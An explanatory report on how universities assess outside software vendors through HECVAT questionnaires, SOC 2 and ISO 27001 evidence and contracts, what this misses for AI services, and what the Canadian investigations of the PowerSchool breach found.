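# Using software vendor risk assessment to audit third-party AI services: what carries over and what does not

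## How a university vets outside software, and what an AI service adds

Universities commonly run course sites, payroll, admissions files and health-centre bookings on software hosted by outside suppliers, so much of their most sensitive information is on other companies' computers. A failure at a supplier can expose students and staff who never chose to deal with it. In May 2026 a criminal group attacked Instructure, the company behind the Canvas course system, and exposed 275 million users at about 9,000 institutions, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Universities Can Manage Vendor Risk After the Canvas Breach* (2026). Vendor risk assessment is an organisation's review of a supplier's security and privacy before buying, and sometimes again during the contract. The buyer is the organisation that purchases and deploys the product, here usually a university, and the vendor is the company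 that sells it.

The review developed around fairly simple promises, such as encrypting stored data, limiting which of the vendor's staff can open it, and recording who did. Each of these is a safeguard, a fixed measure whose presence someone can check. Universities now put AI services through the same review, but they also have to consider behaviour, meaning what the service says or does in response to particular inputs. A university can test only a sample of that behaviour, which may change after the contract is signed.

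Practice varies a good deal from campus to campus. *EDUCAUSE QuickPoll Results* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2024) describes a two-day poll in August 2024 of 170 people who knew how their institutions made these decisions. Of these, 63% reported no formal process, and only 22% said their institution regularly monitored vendors' performance and compliance. On average, five departments shared the work. The organisers recruited through professional groups interested in the subject, so universities as a whole could easily be doing worse. Universities that publish a written procedure are probably among the more organised.

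### Sorting requests by their data

A review starts when a department wants a product. At Arcadia University, a private university in Pennsylvania, the department files a help-desk ticket, discusses the choice with IT staff, and then fills in a form describing the service and the data it will handle. Information security staff sort the request by how sensitive that data is. "Restricted" and "sensitive" data require a full assessment, internal data requires a partial one if the product is new, and public data requires none.

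Other universities define their levels differently. The University of California's *Cybersecurity*, a guide for suppliers, has four levels that depend partly on the consequences of a leak. A leak at the third level would result in small to moderate fines or civil actions, and one at the fourth in significant fines or criminal violations. The University of Central Florida (UCF) has three tiers, and exempts software that runs entirely on UCF's machines and sends nothing to outsiders.

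This step produces a tier, which determines how much documentation the vendor must supply. For highly restricted data, UCF's list includes an outside audit report, a long security questionnaire, proof of cyber insurance, a signed agreement on data handling and a data flow diagram. For restricted data, the university asks for the signed agreement and may also ask for the questionnaire if the vendor's security looks doubtful.

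Arcadia decides which software to assess by the data it holds. A chatbot that answered applicants' questions from the public course catalogue would need no assessment, even if it often gave wrong deadlines, because it would hold only public data. The University of Massachusetts also checks whether a product uses AI. On the form reproduced in UMass' *Total Contract Manager Risk Questionnaire* (2026), staff must declare any product that uses AI or that its seller markets as using it. If they declare one, it gets extra review and a vendor questionnaire becomes compulsory. Staff must also state who will use the product, roughly how many people will use it, and whether university data will train or feed the model.

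### The questionnaire

Universities share a questionnaire called the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, or HECVAT, a spreadsheet workbook that vendors fill in about themselves. It was created to reduce the work of security reviews. EdScoop reported that Jon Allen of Baylor University in Texas found his team was spending 30% of its time reviewing new or possible software, and that colleagues elsewhere had similar experiences. If every campus was asking the same vendors much the same questions, one set of answers could serve them all. The change log kept by the Higher Education Information Security Council (HEISC) dates version 1.00 to 17 October 2016.

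The C in HECVAT first stood for "Cloud". EDUCAUSE Review's *Moving the HECVAT from Cloud to Community* reports that volunteers changed it to "Community" after a year in which they added a questionnaire for equipment installed on campus and a triage sheet for the buyer's own use. At that point, 85 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada had acknowledged using the HECVAT. By late 2024 the number had passed 180, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Coming in January* (2024).

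Three organizations support the toolkit: EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff; Internet2, which runs a research network; and REN-ISAC, through which institutions share warnings of attacks. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education*, volunteers from universities and vendors write the questions and set the default scores. EDUCAUSE holds the copyright and lets universities use and alter the workbook for free. Its *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* lists 4.1.6 as the current version.

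Until 2025 a vendor had to pick among Full, Lite and On-Premise editions of the HECVAT. Version 4, released in February 2025, merged them into one file and added questions on privacy and AI, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025). The vendor now begins with eight required questions, and the answers determine which of the remaining sheets apply. SaltyCloud, which sells software for handling these forms, counts 321 questions in seven sections in *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), but this is not an official figure.

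A typical row holds a question, a yes or no answer, and a space for details. One question in an older Lite form that Cursive Technology (2025) completed is whether the company has a documented change management process, meaning set rules for altering its software. The guidance beside it calls for a summary of that process. The company answered "Yes" and gave the name of a document, "Cursive Technology Policies and Procedures". Until a reviewer follows up, the row records that a policy exists but not what it contains.

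Scoring works by comparison with an answer key. The volunteers have marked one response to each question as compliant. A matching answer raises the vendor's score and a mismatch lowers it, by an amount that depends on an importance level running from minor to critical. EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* describes how the buyer can then adjust nearly all of this. A reviewer may:

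- leave out a whole category, such as card payments, if the university will not use that feature;
- overrule the answer key on a particular question, or change the question's importance;
- mark a question as non-negotiable, which copies it to a "high risk" sheet alongside the critical ones;
- write notes that carry over to the vendor's own sheets, and send the file back for fuller answers.

Open-ended questions count towards the score only after a reviewer has judged the answers. For a low-risk product, the reviewer may read only the critical questions. A privacy specialist has a separate sheet.

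So the percentage means little until a buyer has reviewed the answers behind it. Socrative, a classroom quiz product, advertises 89% overall, 92% on the critical questions and 83% on privacy. Craciun explains in *Vendor Assessment (HECVAT)* that the workbook generated those scores from the company's own responses. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* reassures vendors worried about a low score that it is incomplete until the institution has weighed the answers against its own policies, which is equally true of a high score.

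A vendor has to complete the form only once a year and can give the same file to every customer, so a buyer may be reading answers that are eleven months old. EDUCAUSE does not collect completed forms, and on 31 July 2025 the three organisations closed the shared index where universities could look them up, because many of the forms in it were out of date. Universities still have to read the forms. *HECVAT 2026 Ten Years and the Next Ten Years* (Arbino and Shachmut, 2026) reports that some campuses were using AI to do this by October 2026.

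### What outside assessors attest

Since the questionnaire is the vendor's own account, reviewers of sensitive products also want an attestation, which is a report or certificate in which an outside assessor states that the vendor's safeguards meet stated criteria. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes under professional standards maintained by the American accountants' institute (AICPA & CIMA, *System and Organization Controls*). For a Type I report, the accountant judges only whether the safeguards are suitably designed. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they work in practice and describes the tests and their results. The accounting firm Armanino says a Type I report gives limited assurance and calls a Type II report a significant undertaking. EDUCAUSE tells vendors that most colleges will accept a recent Type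 II report as thorough and authoritative.

Reviewers should first check the scope and period of a SOC 2 report. Pierce (2026) notes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that security is always in scope, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. A vendor can therefore hold a genuine SOC 2 report for which no accountant examined privacy. Intersective's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant To Security* (2025) covers only security, from 4 January to 4 April 2024. It provides three months of past evidence, whereas many Type II reports span a year.

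The vendor describes its own system and chooses the safeguards meant to meet the criteria, so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things tested. The vendor may also exclude its suppliers from the scope of the report. The accountant then does not examine them, and the buyer needs a separate report from each. A SOC 2 report contains an opinion and a list of exceptions, which someone has to read. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the report helps the customer's managers assess risk but does not relieve them of responsibility for it.

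ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that an outside certification body found that the company's management system conforms to the standard. Under such a system, managers identify risks, choose safeguards, assign responsibility, and check and correct the results. The certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter audits in between. It applies to a stated scope, which may be one office or one product line. A companion document, the statement of applicability, lists the safeguards the company has adopted. Unlike a Type II report, the certificate doesn't give the buyer test-by-test results. The University of California accepts either kind of evidence if it covers "an appropriate set of controls", so a reviewer needs to check the certificate's scope.

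Some reviewers also ask for a penetration test report. The vendor hires security specialists to attack its product, and they report the weaknesses they find, usually ranked by severity. Vendors tend to share a summary and withhold the details. This report is the only item in the file written by people who tried to make the product fail, though they tested only the parts of the product, and only on the dates, that the vendor agreed to. Companies have had breaches even when all their certificates were valid.

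### From findings to deletion

The security staff then write up what they have read. At Arcadia, a colleague checks the findings report before it goes to the requesting department and the university's lawyers. The steps from choosing a product to this point take 30 days on average. At UCF, the report summarises the material, the concerns and the recommendations. The vendor does not sign it, but a leader of the purchasing unit must, and if the data belongs to another office, someone senior there may have to sign as well.

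Those signatures record that a named person has accepted a known risk, which is narrower than "approved" suggests. UCF's signatories acknowledge the findings, and they may sign before anyone has acted on the recommendations. Brigham Young University (BYU) says its own review gives reasonable assurance that vendors follow good practices, but expressly does not guarantee against incidents.

Alongside the report, lawyers negotiate the contract, particularly the data processing agreement, which sets out what the vendor may do with the buyer's data and how it must protect, return and delete it. Even for its least sensitive data, UCF wants the contract to require the vendor to use the data only for the agreed purpose, report any breach, and return and purge the data at the end. Ohio University also examines where the data will be stored, how the vendor responds to legal demands for it, and which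 subcontractors are involved. York University in Toronto has departments collect the vendor's standard contract at the outset and check it for terms on data location, destruction and breaches.

The University of California expects a vendor to notify it within 72 hours of identifying an incident, and to give the same notice of major changes. It also requires insurance of $1 million to more than $10 million, depending on the data. Its *Appendix Data Security* (2021) requires the vendor to pass the same terms on, by written contract, to any subprocessor, which is a further company to which the vendor hands the buyer's data.

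A second review, where there is one, comes at renewal. UCF's triggers for a new review include a contract change or renewal, a change in the data shared or how it travels, and a breach. Arcadia's staff ask the vendor whether anything affecting security has changed in the past year. If the vendor says no, the university can rely on the existing questionnaire until it is three years old. This is sensible for a product whose important properties are its safeguards. For an AI service, it works only if the vendor considers a new model a security change, and many would not.

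In the last step, the vendor returns the university's data and deletes its own copies. The university will usually have to take the vendor's word for the deletion, or at best rely on a signed certificate.

### FERPA in outline

Much of this stems from the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), the US law on student records. It applies to institutions that receive money from the US Department of Education, which means nearly all universities. Students may inspect their education records and ask for corrections, and the university generally needs a student's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from them. An exception that makes outsourcing possible lets a university share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest. A contractor can count as a school official if it does work the university's own employees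 would otherwise do and handles the records under the university's direct control. The university bears the main burden of compliance. The department can withdraw its federal funding as a last resort, and can bar a contractor that misuses records from receiving more of them. For this reason, the registrar at UCF may need to sign the assessment report when a product will hold FERPA records.

### The parts of an AI service

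Consider a hypothetical case. A university buys an assistant that reads student records in order to answer advising questions. The seller is a small vendor, which uses another company's model. The product has more moving parts than the chat window suggests:

- The model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and generates a reply. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the reply, and so can simply asking again.
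- The model provider is the company whose model runs inside the vendor's product. Students' questions, and any record data attached to them, normally travel to the provider's servers, which makes the provider a subprocessor.
- The vendor's instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the vendor's software puts in front of every question. They might confine the assistant to course planning and direct students in distress to a human adviser. The vendor can rewrite them in minutes.
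- Retrieved documents are passages that the software looks up and adds to the question, such as degree rules from the catalogue.
- Connected tools are functions in other systems, for example fetching a transcript or booking an appointment. The model generates a request in a set format, and the vendor's software carries it out using access rights that the university has granted.
- Logs are the stored questions, retrieved passages, tool requests and answers. The vendor and the provider may each keep a set, and both sets contain student data.

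Suppose a student asks whether dropping chemistry would delay graduation. The software fetches the transcript and finds the degree rules, then sends both to the provider with the instructions and the question. The model generates a paragraph, and the software shows it to the student and saves a copy.

The procedure was designed to cover much of this, including encryption in transit to the provider, limits on who can open the logs, the provider's place in the contract and the purge of data at the end. The reviewer just has more places to check. The small vendor's SOC 2 report may well not cover the provider, so the reviewer should ask for the provider's report too.

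The paragraph the student reads can be wrong even when every safeguard works. For example, the model can overlook a prerequisite even though the transcript arrived encrypted, the right student saw it, and the log is complete. The paragraph can also change even if no one touches a safeguard, because the provider updates the model, the vendor edits its instructions, or the advising office revises a document. UCF and Arcadia describe their procedures in some detail, but neither lists a step in which a reviewer asks the product questions.

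Universities have begun to adapt their vetting to AI, mostly by checking how products handle data. *EDUCAUSE QuickPoll Results* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025) describes a May 2025 poll with 270 responses, in which 49% said their procurement process took account of AI products. (The article also gives 44% for larger institutions and 27% for smaller ones, which cannot average to 49%, so the figures are rough.) When asked what reviewers examined, 86% reported data security and 77% reported the use of institutional data for training. Algorithmic bias came last at 30%, and it is the only factor the article mentions that concerns how a product handles different people's cases. Among those with an AI process in place, 36% said they repeated the AI questions after purchase.

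## What the people who run vendor reviews say about them

*Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2024) reports how vendor reviews go in practice, based on interviews with 13 people who choose, vet or install teaching software at seven US universities. They included three chief information security officers, a chief information officer and three deputies, and seven of the 13 worked in the South. The interviews took place between August 2023 and April 2024. The researchers found candidates on university websites and among their own contacts, and asked early participants to suggest others. They sent 51 invitations, about a quarter of which led to interviews.

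Two of the researchers separately labelled the remarks in four transcripts by topic, combined their labels, and then did the same with four more. When they compared their labelling of three transcripts, they scored above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. So they probably labelled the remarks consistently, though this doesn't show that the remarks were accurate. The researchers acknowledge that not every participant was asked every follow-up question, that so small a sample may not represent universities in general, and that participants may have wanted to look good. Such participants would presumably have played down their own weaknesses, so the weaknesses they did admit deserve some weight.

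### The vendor's own answers

The universities relied mostly on vendors' own accounts of their security, usually in the HECVAT questionnaire. A security chief in the Midwest saw limited value in this, because if a vendor lies, "you have no way to detect" it. A deputy chief information officer said vendors sometimes gave ambiguous answers, and that the security team was too small to check every statement.

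Eight of the 13 dealt with several hundred products each. UpGuard's *2026 Higher Education Third-Party Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found similar numbers, with more than 105,000 vendor relationships at 515 US institutions, or about 200 each. (UpGuard sells vendor risk software, so it has a reason to make the problem look large.) In the August 2024 poll in EDUCAUSE Review, 44% of respondents named the volume and complexity of vendor relationships among their top three difficulties, and 39% named a shortage of money or staff.

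Even so, the participants had some use for the questionnaire. A security chief in the Northeast read the answers for signs of effort. A vendor that answered every question in two words had probably not taken the form seriously, while detailed answers that fitted the product were mildly reassuring. Detail is likely to be a weaker signal now that a vendor can have an AI model write a paragraph for every question.

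The same security chief also valued the completed form as a written record of what the vendor said it was doing, which the university can point to if something goes wrong later. That helps in a dispute but doesn't catch a false answer beforehand, and this participant also wanted to see a SOC 2 report and a penetration test.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what reviewers do and what frustrates them. They can't show how often a review misses a fault, because reviewers can't count the false answers they fail to detect. Someone has to look inside the vendor to find those, as investigators did after the breach at the school-records company PowerSchool.

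Polls of reviewers have the same weakness. In the EDUCAUSE Review poll, 90% of respondents whose institution had a formal process called its efforts effective, compared with 51% of those with an informal one. But they were rating their own institutions, and so few respondents reported regular monitoring of vendors that it is hard to see how most of them would know whether those efforts worked.

### Refusals and bargaining power

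Some vendors refuse to fill in the questionnaire. The Midwestern security chief expected this from big companies and from those whose main customers are outside higher education, since one university's business matters little to them.

University security officers had swapped similar stories in a June 2021 email thread titled "HECVAT - Vendor Refusal". One of them, at Montgomery College, interpreted refusals differently. In her experience, the vendors who refused were new to the market or to universities and had not yet built a proper security programme. So a refusal can mean a vendor has little to show, or that it doesn't need the sale. Isaac Straley, then security chief at the University of Toronto, wrote that the reason for a refusal was an important factor in his decision.

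Other vendors only partly complied. One sent Montgomery College a PDF it had scored itself and would not release the spreadsheet, so the college could not do its own scoring. Another contributor complained of receiving out-of-date versions.

The officers responded to refusals in different ways. Kimmitt (2021), security chief at the University of Tulsa, sometimes moved on to the next vendor and sometimes signed a confidentiality agreement to get the information. When he could not choose a different vendor, he asked the company to sign a standard data agreement covering most of the critical points. This gives the university a promise about the data but no description of the safeguards behind it. People who write to such a mailing list have usually just had a problem, so the thread is weak evidence of how common refusals are.

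One of the seven universities in the 2024 interviews had adopted the mandatory security questions that its state government wrote for state agencies. A vendor that answered "no" to any of them could not sign the contract. None of the other six universities had built state rules into its contracts and assessments.

More often, universities gain what leverage they have by acting together. All 13 participants used contacts at other universities to vet vendors, and five said they consulted those contacts before completing a purchase. The Midwestern security chief recalled that a warning from another school led staff to find the same fault in their own product. An East Coast chief information officer said the major companies would change only if higher education as a whole pressed them.

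The same officer said that vendors deliberately keep universities from comparing terms by avoiding talk of what other customers have negotiated and by contractually forbidding customers to share their terms. Kelso and colleagues add that most universities and community colleges don't belong to these coalitions anyway. Since the interviews, universities have also lost the shared index of completed HECVATs.

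Pooling reviews probably helps less with AI services. If one campus discovers that a vendor does not encrypt its backups, the finding matters to every customer. A report that an AI assistant gives good advice is less useful to another campus, where the assistant would work from different documents and instructions.

### After the contract is signed

The participants' contracts ran for three to five years. Kelso and colleagues found that universities could demand evidence before signing, but afterward could not audit the product until the next renewal. A deputy chief information officer said that their university had no audit process after purchase, and called this a gap. Some universities ran yearly audits and penetration tests, but mainly on their own systems and on products that connect directly to them. The Midwestern security chief had no particular way to test whether a vendor was abusing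 the university's data.

Inspections seem to be rare in general. In the EDUCAUSE Review poll, about 15 people out of 170 said that their regular monitoring included audits or inspections of vendors, which is 40% of those who reported regular monitoring.

Five participants worried about subprocessors. The East Coast officer compared reviewing them to the computer game Minesweeper, where one click can open a whole new area of the board. Two participants said their universities made vendors name their subprocessors at the start and required audits of some. The deputy chief information officer at one of these universities said staff would not learn of a later change until renewal unless the vendor told them, because "there's no contractual trigger".

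A university can write a contract term that requires the vendor to give notice of changes. The University of California, for example, expects notice of major changes, but it depends on the vendor to send it. A term about changes of subprocessor would also miss an important change in an AI service, because a model provider can replace its model while remaining the same subprocessor.

The same deputy said that, under US Department of Education guidance they called "very, very sketchy", the university is ultimately liable if data leaks, because it runs the application. Their security chief had estimated that losing all of the university's health records could bring a fine of about $50 million.

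Participants regarded the contract as their most serious leverage. But vendors press for terms that limit their own liability, and the university has to accept them or give up the product. The deputy also pointed out that a university often learns of a violation only after the data is gone.

The reviewers had the least evidence about whether vendors deleted data. The East Coast officer said that the university might get confirmation of deletion as few as half the times it left a vendor. Whether staff pursued the rest depended on the data. They would certainly pursue a vendor that held 200,000 alumni records with Social Security numbers, but probably not one that held a list of 1,000 first names. The Northeastern security chief thought that a signed assurance gave some legal protection, but none of the universities could inspect a vendor's systems to confirm that the data was gone.

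### Purchases that no one reviews

These accounts concern only products that reach a reviewer. The deputy chief information officer also described departments buying cloud software for $40 a month without going through purchasing, so the university was largely unaware of it.

In *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions and their Privacy*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2026) studied such tools from the users' side. In October and November 2024 they surveyed educators through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They dropped 75 of the 450 responses as careless, duplicated or machine-written. One check was an instruction hidden in white text that only software would read. Of the remaining 375 responses, 124 came from higher education and the rest from schools.

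The researchers surveyed only people who had used tools their institution did not provide, so the survey cannot measure what share of educators do this. They also asked each person for at least three examples, which inflates the total of 1,373 apps. The number of different apps, 494, is more informative, and it is far more than a small security team could review.

University educators named ChatGPT more often than any other tool, with 24 of the 124 listing it. Only about a quarter of the university group knew of any policy on such tools. Across the whole sample, 117 people had picked their own tool even though their institution offered an alternative, and just 24 mentioned security or privacy as a reason. Of the 107 educators whose institution had warned them about risks, only 33 changed what they did.

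Unreviewed tools aren't always separate from reviewed ones. The university educators reported 116 apps that they had connected to systems licensed by their institution, and 140 that required students to register with university credentials. An app's terms can also differ when the institution has no contract. The researchers read the policies of 14 popular apps, and five of the companies stated that they complied with FERPA only if an institution held the licence.

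The researchers also surveyed 21 administrators, 19 of them in higher education. Three said their institution strictly prohibited unapproved tools, and 13 said it decided case by case. Seven had recommended such tools to instructors, often to meet a need that the licensed products did not. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (Kelso, Soshitaishvili and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that one administrator named Canva, Slack and ChatGPT as common recommendations. Another described unvetted add-ons that collected names, email addresses and student ID numbers. Counts from 21 volunteers prove little about universities at large, but they suggest that strict review of official purchases can push people towards tools with no review at all. One educator complained that the institution offered no workable route to new technology, "so [I] have to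 go against it".

### What worried reviewers about AI

In the 2024 interviews, participants' concerns about AI were mostly about data. The Northeastern security chief wanted to know whether a vendor would train its model on university data, where it would store the data, and who it would share the data with. A West Coast chief technology officer said that confidentiality terms would typically bar vendors from using the data for other purposes, but acknowledged that a company might still be mining it "at a high level" to improve its product. Another participant remembered a vendor that stopped using student data after universities objected.

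Kelso and colleagues criticise the HECVAT and SOC 2 for focusing on unauthorised access, when a vendor authorised to hold the data may still misuse it. The HECVAT's newer privacy and AI questions partly address this criticism, but the university still relies on the vendor's answers.

Of the participants quoted in the study, only the deputy chief information officer asked whether an AI product gets things right. They were talking about AI security tools that a university might use to defend itself, and asked, "If such a tool works 90% of the time, what about the other 10%?"

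An IT support worker in the South came closest to testing behaviour. This worker normally ran a new product on a test system for at least a month and tried every scenario that might break it. This would be a sensible way to examine an AI assistant too, but the results would apply only to the model and instructions in place during the test, and some universities don't have the staff to run even one.

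Some reviewers elsewhere were also unsure how AI had affected risk. In the 2024 EDUCAUSE Review poll, 34% of respondents said that AI in vendors' products had increased the risk, only 1% said it had reduced the risk, and 32% did not know.

### Do city governments report the same problems?

City employees who deal with AI vendors mostly report the same problems, along with some that are specific to AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and checked their accounts against the cities' purchasing handbooks and policies. They also recruited through personal contacts, and their sample leans towards large cities. Employees of smaller cities often felt less prepared, so the problems may be worse across US cities in general. The researchers did not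 interview vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026) later did, in studying a questionnaire that some cities have drawn on.

City staff, like university departments, could often buy cheap software without review. Many cities let employees use a government card for purchases below a certain price, and free tools such as ChatGPT also fell under the limit. In one city, the IT department had trouble learning of these purchases before staff made them. Cities set these limits because they use price as a guide to risk, which works badly for a free transcription tool that records confidential meetings.

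Vendors refused to give cities a good deal of information, often claiming it was a trade secret. City employees could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on city data, or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. One city made its AI review a condition of purchase, and when a vendor there called basic performance figures "proprietary", the official in charge rejected the product. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead anyway.

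A privacy manager said that her department asked vendors for accuracy figures but did not know what counted as a good result. This differs from the universities' complaint that they could not verify answers, because even a reviewer with correct figures would not know whether to approve the product. Vendors also tested on their own private data, which made it hard to compare products. In one purchase, nobody discussed with the vendor the risk that the chatbot would give out wrong information.

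Cities had to sign a contract before they could use paywalled systems, and several city employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities had already bought, and some would not let the city opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but others struggled to switch off features in software they needed. A review done only at purchase would not cover these additions.

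Once a system was in use, vendors often supplied no evaluation of how well it worked. One city had bought a gunshot detection system, and the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so the staff devised their own measures. Four of the 19 participants described evaluating AI systems themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues would prefer that cities evaluate the systems, partly because vendors have little reason to report bad results, but several employees doubted they had the capacity.

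## What breach investigations found behind contracts and certificates

The university reviewers interviewed in 2023 and 2024 had no way to detect a false answer from a vendor. A regulator investigating a breach can sometimes compare what the vendor promised with what it actually did. Two Canadian privacy commissioners made this comparison in 2025 for PowerSchool, whose student information system stores enrolment, attendance, grades and medical notes for schools across North America. The system is an ordinary database product, so AI did not cause the faults they found.

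Regulators investigate vendors after something has gone wrong, so their cases can't show how often contracts and certificates fail. That would require also counting the vendors with similar paperwork that had no breach, including those with the same weaknesses that nobody attacked. The record of breaches is also incomplete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 1,969 breaches in official US notices from the first half of 2026, and for one in three the public record does not reveal the cause. A well-documented case can still show how a particular weakness got past a review.

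### A support login that opened the schools' databases

*Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC), covers 33 schools, school boards and other educational bodies, and more than 700,000 people. *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), by Ontario's commissioner (IPC), covers 20 school boards, the education ministry and about 3.86 million people. Both offices worked mainly from documents and written answers, including a report by CrowdStrike, a security firm that investigated the attack for PowerSchool.

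Between 19 and 28 December 2024, an attacker used the stolen username and password of a PowerSchool technical support contractor to log in to PowerSource. Schools used this web portal to ask for help, and support staff could use it to connect to a school's database and fix problems. The attacker then used the same username and password to get into the databases and copy the tables of students and teachers. Schools that kept the database on their own premises were also exposed, because the portal could connect to those machines too. PowerSchool learned of the theft from a ransom demand. A 19-year-old American student later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to four years in prison.

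Someone had used the same login between 16 August and 17 September. CrowdStrike could not tell whether this was the same person, or whether they had taken anything, because the database logs did not go back far enough.

The contracts differed from school to school, but most contained much the same promises.

| What PowerSchool promised | What the commissioners found |
|---|---|
| To secure logins at or above "applicable standards" | A password alone opened the support portal, and company policy allowed passwords of eight characters |
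| To limit access to staff who needed it | Support staff could connect to many schools' databases at any time, whether or not the school had asked for help |
| To assess risks at least once a year | The assessments PowerSchool produced had not identified the portal's weaknesses |
| To have outside auditors check its security | Auditors did so, but their SOC 2 report left out the portal |
| To give notice within 72 hours if an outsider gained access | Schools heard on 7 January 2025, ten days after the ransom demand |
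| To delete data after a contract ended | One school division's data was still online more than three years later |

In the Alberta commissioner's view, the agreements with PowerSchool appeared to meet the schools' legal duty to protect the data, and it was reasonable for the schools to have relied on them. But PowerSchool's practice fell short of the agreements' terms.

The Ontario IPC was less satisfied with some of the paperwork. Some agreements dated back to 2011, and some boards had no signed agreement, only a quote they renewed each year that referred to PowerSchool's standard terms. Many contracts also required the schools' users to log in with a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, wherever the product allowed it, but don't appear to have required the same of PowerSchool's own staff.

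### What PowerSchool disputed

PowerSchool objected to many of the Alberta findings and described the stolen password as complex. Alberta OIPC replied that the password was ten characters long, all lowercase letters except for one digit. It added that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only check. The commissioner may have been a little harsh, because Ontario IPC dates that guidance to 2025, after the attack.

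The password's length may not have mattered. PowerSchool's experts never worked out how the attacker got the login, and an attacker who stole the password would not have needed to guess it. The lack of a second check at login was a more serious fault, since one would probably have stopped someone who already had the password. PowerSchool told Alberta only that such checks "varied across PowerSchool products and platforms". It acknowledged to Ontario that its staff could enter the portal without a second check, and explained that the portal was old and had not been designed for one.

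The two offices disagree about how the attacker got from the portal into the databases. Each school's system had a setting that let support staff connect. PowerSchool maintained that the setting was on by default for only the first 30 days, and that afterwards only the customer could turn it on. Alberta OIPC rejected this, partly because every affected school had the setting on. That is weak evidence, because the attacker could get in only where the setting was on, so every affected school would have had it on whatever the default was. The schools' accounts are better evidence. One school understood that the setting had been on by default, and another reported that none of its staff had known the setting existed.

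In a report dated the same day, the Ontario IPC accepted that many boards had chosen "always on" themselves. Some schools may have chosen the setting, and others may never have known about it. The Alberta OIPC added that leaving the connection open for even 30 days would fall below the standard. Whether or not a school chose the setting, it would have had to check its own system's settings to find the problem, because nothing in the contract or the certificates would have revealed it.

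One objection did change a finding. Alberta's commissioner had said in a draft that PowerSchool broke its own policy, which barred system administrators from logging in remotely with their most powerful accounts. PowerSchool pointed out that the stolen login belonged to a support account with narrower rights. The commissioner accepted that PowerSchool had followed the policy, but found that the policy had no rule for support accounts, even though they could open the databases.

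PowerSchool argued that the time limit for giving notice of the breach should run from when it had confirmed whose data was affected, and that ten days was a reasonable time to get this right. Alberta OIPC accepted that such checks take time, but noted that the contract's 72-hour limit applied to cases where an outsider had gained access, which was already clear on 28 December. In Ontario, the limits ranged from 24 to 72 hours, and some contracts had none. Under at least one version, the limit began only when the company "objectively confirms" a breach. Ontario IPC thought PowerSchool had apparently confirmed this one by 29 December, so the notice was late even under that wording.

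PowerSchool also kept data that a former customer had asked it to delete. An Alberta school division ended its contract with PowerSchool in August 2021. In July 2022 its staff noticed that the system was still online and asked PowerSchool to purge the data and take the system down. Two weeks later a PowerSchool manager replied that the decommissioning was complete. In January 2025, after the breach notice arrived, the division's staff found that they could still log in and see the data, which the attacker had taken.

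The Alberta OIPC attributed some of this to a misunderstanding, since neither side had properly settled what would happen to the data. But a school division in Saskatchewan had a very similar experience. PowerSchool acknowledged that it had not removed some former customers' data, citing "unintentional implementation gaps". These two cases suggest that the university staff in the earlier interviews were right to worry about deletion. PowerSchool has since adopted a policy of issuing a certificate of destruction, but customers can't check a certificate any more easily than an email.

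### Why the audits missed the portal

PowerSchool had kept its promise to have outside auditors check its security. It held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report for the year to 30 June 2024, and another outside firm had run a penetration test that spring. The Alberta OIPC asked why these assessments had not caught the password-only login. PowerSchool answered that it "was not made aware of why specific risks were not previously identified".

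Neither the SOC 2 report nor the penetration test covered the PowerSource portal. The accountants had examined PowerSchool's "core products", including the student information system, and the penetration testers had tried to break into its administrator, teacher and parent pages and its phone apps. Alberta OIPC held PowerSchool responsible for this gap because a company knows its own systems best and decides which of them to have assessed. PowerSchool's own rules also required a yearly penetration test of any application with active customers, but Ontario IPC received no evidence that anyone had ever tested the portal.

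A careful reader of the SOC 2 report could have seen that the portal was missing from the list of products. But the reader would have recognised the problem only if they knew that the portal could open the student database, and staff at some of the schools did not know this. Asking PowerSchool "which other systems can reach our data?" might have revealed the portal's access, if the company had answered fully.

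Ontario's school boards would have had trouble getting the report. Most had no formal system for checking that PowerSchool kept its promises, and many reviewed the contract only when the service had problems. Many said they had relied on a statement on PowerSchool's website that it had been certified in 2022. Most boards had concluded from such statements that the company "must have demonstrated" reasonable safeguards to its auditors.

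Most of the contracts entitled the boards to information about the certificate and the SOC 2 reports. PowerSchool posted reports to an online account that customers could open, but one board reported that the company sent no alert when it added one. When the boards asked for the 2024 reports during the investigation, PowerSchool refused to release them without assurances of confidentiality, and did so only after Ontario IPC intervened. PowerSchool says it posted the SOC 2 report around October 2024, but the investigator could not confirm this. After the breach, the boards also asked for the 2025 security tests to see whether they now covered the portal, but did not receive them.

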